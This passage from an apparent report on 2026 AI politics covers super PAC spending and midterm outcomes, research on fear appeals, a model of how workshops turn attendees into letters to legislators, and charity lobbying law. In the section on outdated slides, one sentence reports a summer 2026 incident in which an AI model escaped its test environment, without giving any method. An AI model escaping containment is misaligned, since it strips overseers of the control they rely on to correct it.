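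In late summer 2026 the network's non-profit arm, Build American AI, began a public advertising campaign worth "millions of dollars" in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas. The ads argue that driving data centres away would mean fewer jobs and weaken America's lead. Wilkins (2026), in *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads*, doubts the campaign will work, because a University of Pennsylvania survey that August found that 61% of adults opposed new data centres near them, up 12 points from March.

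Some of the industry's messages may reach people without a label saying who paid for them. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) summarises a WIRED investigation that tied undisclosed advertising on TikTok and Instagram to Build American AI. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* concludes that more than 80 influencers on X were probably paid to share mostly pro-industry articles, including attacks on "AI doomers", though most of its evidence is a pattern of similar posts. Both publishers campaign against the companies. Safety groups also pay creators, so an exercise in finding out who paid for a video would be fair to both sides.

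David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's low opinion of AI. The criticism became more serious after somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that an account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and that OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed inflammatory talk by "doomers". One attack is weak evidence about how a book affects its readers, since most of them never attack anyone. Even so, anyone who tells an audience that a company may kill their children should also say plainly that violence is wrong and would not make AI safer.

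### The November 2026 results

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That would have paid for 28 workshops, at $300 each, in every public library system in the United States. Gage, using a different tracker, puts the total at $72.3 million, of which industry groups spent $27.9 million. Safety groups and their allies spent more than the industry did, so the industry lost to a well-funded opponent.

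| Network | Who is behind it | What it wants | General election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Venture capitalists and OpenAI's president | Light national regulation that overrides state laws | Won safe seats, lost its competitive races |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Binding safety rules, with support from both parties | Its Democrats won, most of its Republicans lost |
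| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees, teachers' and professors' unions | To make AI companies' political money a liability | All five candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic campaign veterans | Regulation of AI and data centres | All six candidates it opposed lost |

The last two networks' record is less remarkable than it looks. Both opposed Jon Husted of Ohio, so the eleven defeats involved ten people, and nine of them were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Public First offers a better comparison because it backed candidates of both parties for the same reason. The Democrats it backed won and most of the Republicans lost, which suggests that party mattered far more than AI money did.

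Leading the Future mostly avoided close races in the autumn. Sledge found that by late October the AI networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. A campaign that backs favourites can still claim a good record. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that served as a model for the AI ones. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future lost every competitive race it entered, though writers disagree on how many there were. Gage counts three, while Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only the South Carolina Senate race.

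Its most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. It spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, the legislator behind the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Encode AI, which supports regulation, says Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks began. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) argued the day before the vote that the attacks had backfired. They may have raised Bores's profile, but he still lost, so the result was mixed for the funders on both sides.

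In an exit poll for the 2026 midterms, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, although Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, point out that more people named corruption, the cost of living or the war with Iran. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits opposition to data centres with helping to shape key races. Hashim thinks AI did not decide people's votes outside some local contests, and he is probably right. The ballot measures on data centres are the exception because people were voting on that issue alone.

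The campaign also changed the conditions for public education. Democrats aired advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 races, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Gage describes a faction that wants Democrats to become the party that stands up to the industry. If the faction succeeds, a library or a politically mixed congregation may find it harder to schedule a talk on AI risk, because the talk will sound partisan.

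Leading the Future reported no new donations in the quarter before the election (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*), but it ended the campaign with more than $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028.

### Why worried people do little

Most people who worry about AI never write to a politician or go to a meeting. Campaigners sometimes respond by trying to worry them more. Research on fear appeals, which warn people of a danger in order to change their behaviour, suggests that worry alone is not enough to make people act.

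In 1965 Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave Yale students booklets on the dangers of tetanus. Some students also got a map showing the campus health centre and a suggestion to plan when they would go. About 28% of those with the map and plan got the injection, compared with about 3% of those who only read a booklet. It made little difference whether the booklet was frightening or mild. But in a group that received the plan without a booklet, nobody went, so the students seem to have needed both a reason to get the injection and a plan for getting it.

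Kim Witte's 1992 "extended parallel process model" is one explanation of why some people act on a threat and others don't. People first judge whether the threat is serious and likely to affect them. If it is, they consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could do it. They act if they believe both, and otherwise deal with their fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

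Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers in 2015, with more than 27,000 participants, and found that fear appeals had a modest effect on average. The appeals worked better when they told people that they could act and that acting would help, and when they asked for a single act rather than a lasting habit. The researchers found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired. A speaker who describes catastrophic risk without offering an action will probably miss an opportunity to prompt one, but is unlikely to do much harm.

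A tetanus injection protects the person who has it, but one letter about AI does almost nothing unless many other people write too. The audience therefore has to believe that people acting together can influence AI, and many don't seem to. In Pew Research Center's 2025 surveys, most Americans felt they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, and most wanted more control. Many people in the Seismic Foundation's focus groups likewise saw retraining as their own problem. These findings are evidence of a sense of powerlessness, but the researchers didn't check whether people who felt powerless took less action.

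People's behaviour in 2026 suggests that such fatalism is shallow, or at least depends on what they can do. Residents who may have felt helpless about AI in general voted readily against a nearby data centre. More than a quarter of participants in the British message trial signed a real petition when the researchers offered them one.

Organisers have mostly responded by asking people to do something smaller. ControlAI's website has a form for contacting legislators, and one of its videos with creators was called "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The title has both things a message needs under Witte's model, a threat and an easy response, but it greatly exaggerates what the response can do. A speaker could honestly say that one letter rarely changes a vote, but that legislators' offices count letters and local campaigns have won.

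### From 1,000 attendees to a letter

Making action easier can have a large effect. The table uses assumed rates to compare two versions of a workshop on AI risk for 1,000 attendees. In one, they go home with a web address. In the other, the trainer gives them their legislator's contact details and sets aside ten minutes for anyone who wants to write.

| Step | Rate, web address | People left | Rate, writing in the room | People left |
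|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want something done about AI | 60% | 600 | 60% | 600 |
| Think a legislator might respond | 40% | 240 | 40% | 240 |
| Know whom to write to and what to ask for | 50% | 120 | 100% | 240 |
| Decide to write | 50% | 60 | 50% | 120 |
| Send the letter | 25% | 15 | 80% | 96 |

Fifty workshops of 20 people, at $300 per workshop, would cost $15,000. That is $1,000 per letter in the first version and about $156 in the second.

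Making people more worried has much less effect. If the first version convinced all 1,000 people that something should be done, it would still produce only 25 letters. Doubling the share who think a legislator might respond would produce 30 letters. Three in four of the people who reach the last step of that version drop out there, a larger share than at any other step. This is realistic. In 2006 Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments and found that fairly large increases in people's intentions led to much smaller changes in what they did.

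Even the higher rates may be too low. About half of the people at the Women's Institute evening in Randwick handed in a message card, though writing a card that the speaker collects is easier than signing a letter to a politician.

The Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that studies how Congress works, has found that congressional staff think personal messages from constituents influence undecided members far more than form letters do, so 15 people describing their own jobs could have more influence than 96 people copying a paragraph off a screen. A trainer who wants to educate should also let people write against regulation, or write nothing.

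### Slides that go out of date

Trainers who teach about AI have to update their material more often than the Committee for Nuclear Information, which could explain strontium-90 in the same way for years because the chemistry didn't change. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found in March 2025 that the length of software tasks AI could complete had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, a slide that gives the current task length will be too low by a factor of two after seven months and by a factor of about six after 18.

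Events also make the material outdated. The library slides date from January 2026, before that summer's incident in which an AI model escaped its test environment. Engagious later built its most convincing script around that incident. Hashim and Irwin report that in October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over alleged harm to minors, and the US government's new Super Intelligence Force asked for a system for reporting AI incidents. A handout on either subject written in September would already need correcting.

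Checking 60 slides at five minutes each takes five hours. If 50 volunteers each did this every three months, they would spend a total of 1,000 hours a year. If one person did the checking and the rest spent an hour each quarter learning the changes, the total would fall to about 216 hours. But the checking would then depend on one volunteer, and volunteers leave. Paid staff don't guarantee up-to-date material either, as Elements of AI's outdated page on cloned voices shows.

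Trainers have tried a few ways to keep their material current. Live demonstrations, such as CivAI's and the one in Randwick, can stay current because the trainer can use a new AI system without rewriting the talk. Links to forecasts also help, provided that the slide doesn't include an outdated forecast as well. Open licences let anyone correct a course, but old copies stay in circulation. Nobody seems to have compared these methods, though trainers could easily put a date on every slide.

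It also helps to teach advice that lasts, such as hanging up and calling back on a number you already know, which is as sound now as it was in 2018. Listening for a robotic voice was sensible advice then but is dangerous now.

### What charities may say

Many of the hosts and conveners are charities. The law limits how far charities can move from teaching into campaigning, though less strictly than many trustees think.

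American charities in the main tax-exempt category, 501(c)(3), may not support or oppose political candidates. It is less clear whether this ban covers a sermon to the preacher's own congregation, because the tax authority told a court in 2025 that it did not. Charities may lobby for laws as long as lobbying is not a substantial part of their work. Most charities, but not churches, can replace that vague test with a formula based on their spending. Under the formula, a charity that spends $500,000 a year on its mission may spend up to $100,000 on lobbying, including up to $25,000 on urging the public to contact legislators.

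Spending counts towards that smaller limit only if the message refers to specific legislation, takes a view on it and encourages people to act. Spending on a talk about why advanced AI might be dangerous wouldn't count unless the talk did all three, for example by ending with a request that everyone write in support of the Sanders and Casar bill. Most charities can legally include the ten minutes of letter-writing, but they have to record what it costs. Campaigning on a ballot measure counts as lobbying rather than electioneering, so a charity could also take a side in a data-centre vote. A public library usually can't, because it is part of local government and state laws restrict the use of public money for campaigns.

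In England and Wales, a charity may campaign for a change in the law if that serves its charitable purpose, but campaigning can't be its purpose, and it may not support a political party. Teaching people in order to promote a political view doesn't count as a charitable purpose either. In 2000 the Court of Appeal refused charitable status to a project to educate the public about militarism and disarmament, because its real aim was to promote the view that disarmament was the way to peace. A charity set up to teach that superintelligence must be banned could be refused for the same reason, though one that explained the arguments for and against a ban would be much less likely to be.

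British groups also have to register with the Electoral Commission before they spend more than £10,000 on certain campaigning in the year before a general election. Many charities said the 2014 law behind these rules had made them more cautious. Lord Hodgson, who reviewed the law for the government in 2016, recommended shortening the period to four months, but the government did not change it.

The usual American solution is to run two organisations. Demand Progress, for example, runs campaigns, while its education fund does charitable work. Leading the Future and Public First similarly combine non-profits with super PACs. This arrangement keeps the accounts legal, but it requires two boards and two sets of books, which volunteers can rarely manage. It also does little to separate education from campaigning for an audience that sees the same speaker represent both organisations. A small group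 could get much of the benefit with less work by ending the lesson, announcing a break and letting a separate campaign group hold a meeting afterwards for anyone who wants to stay.
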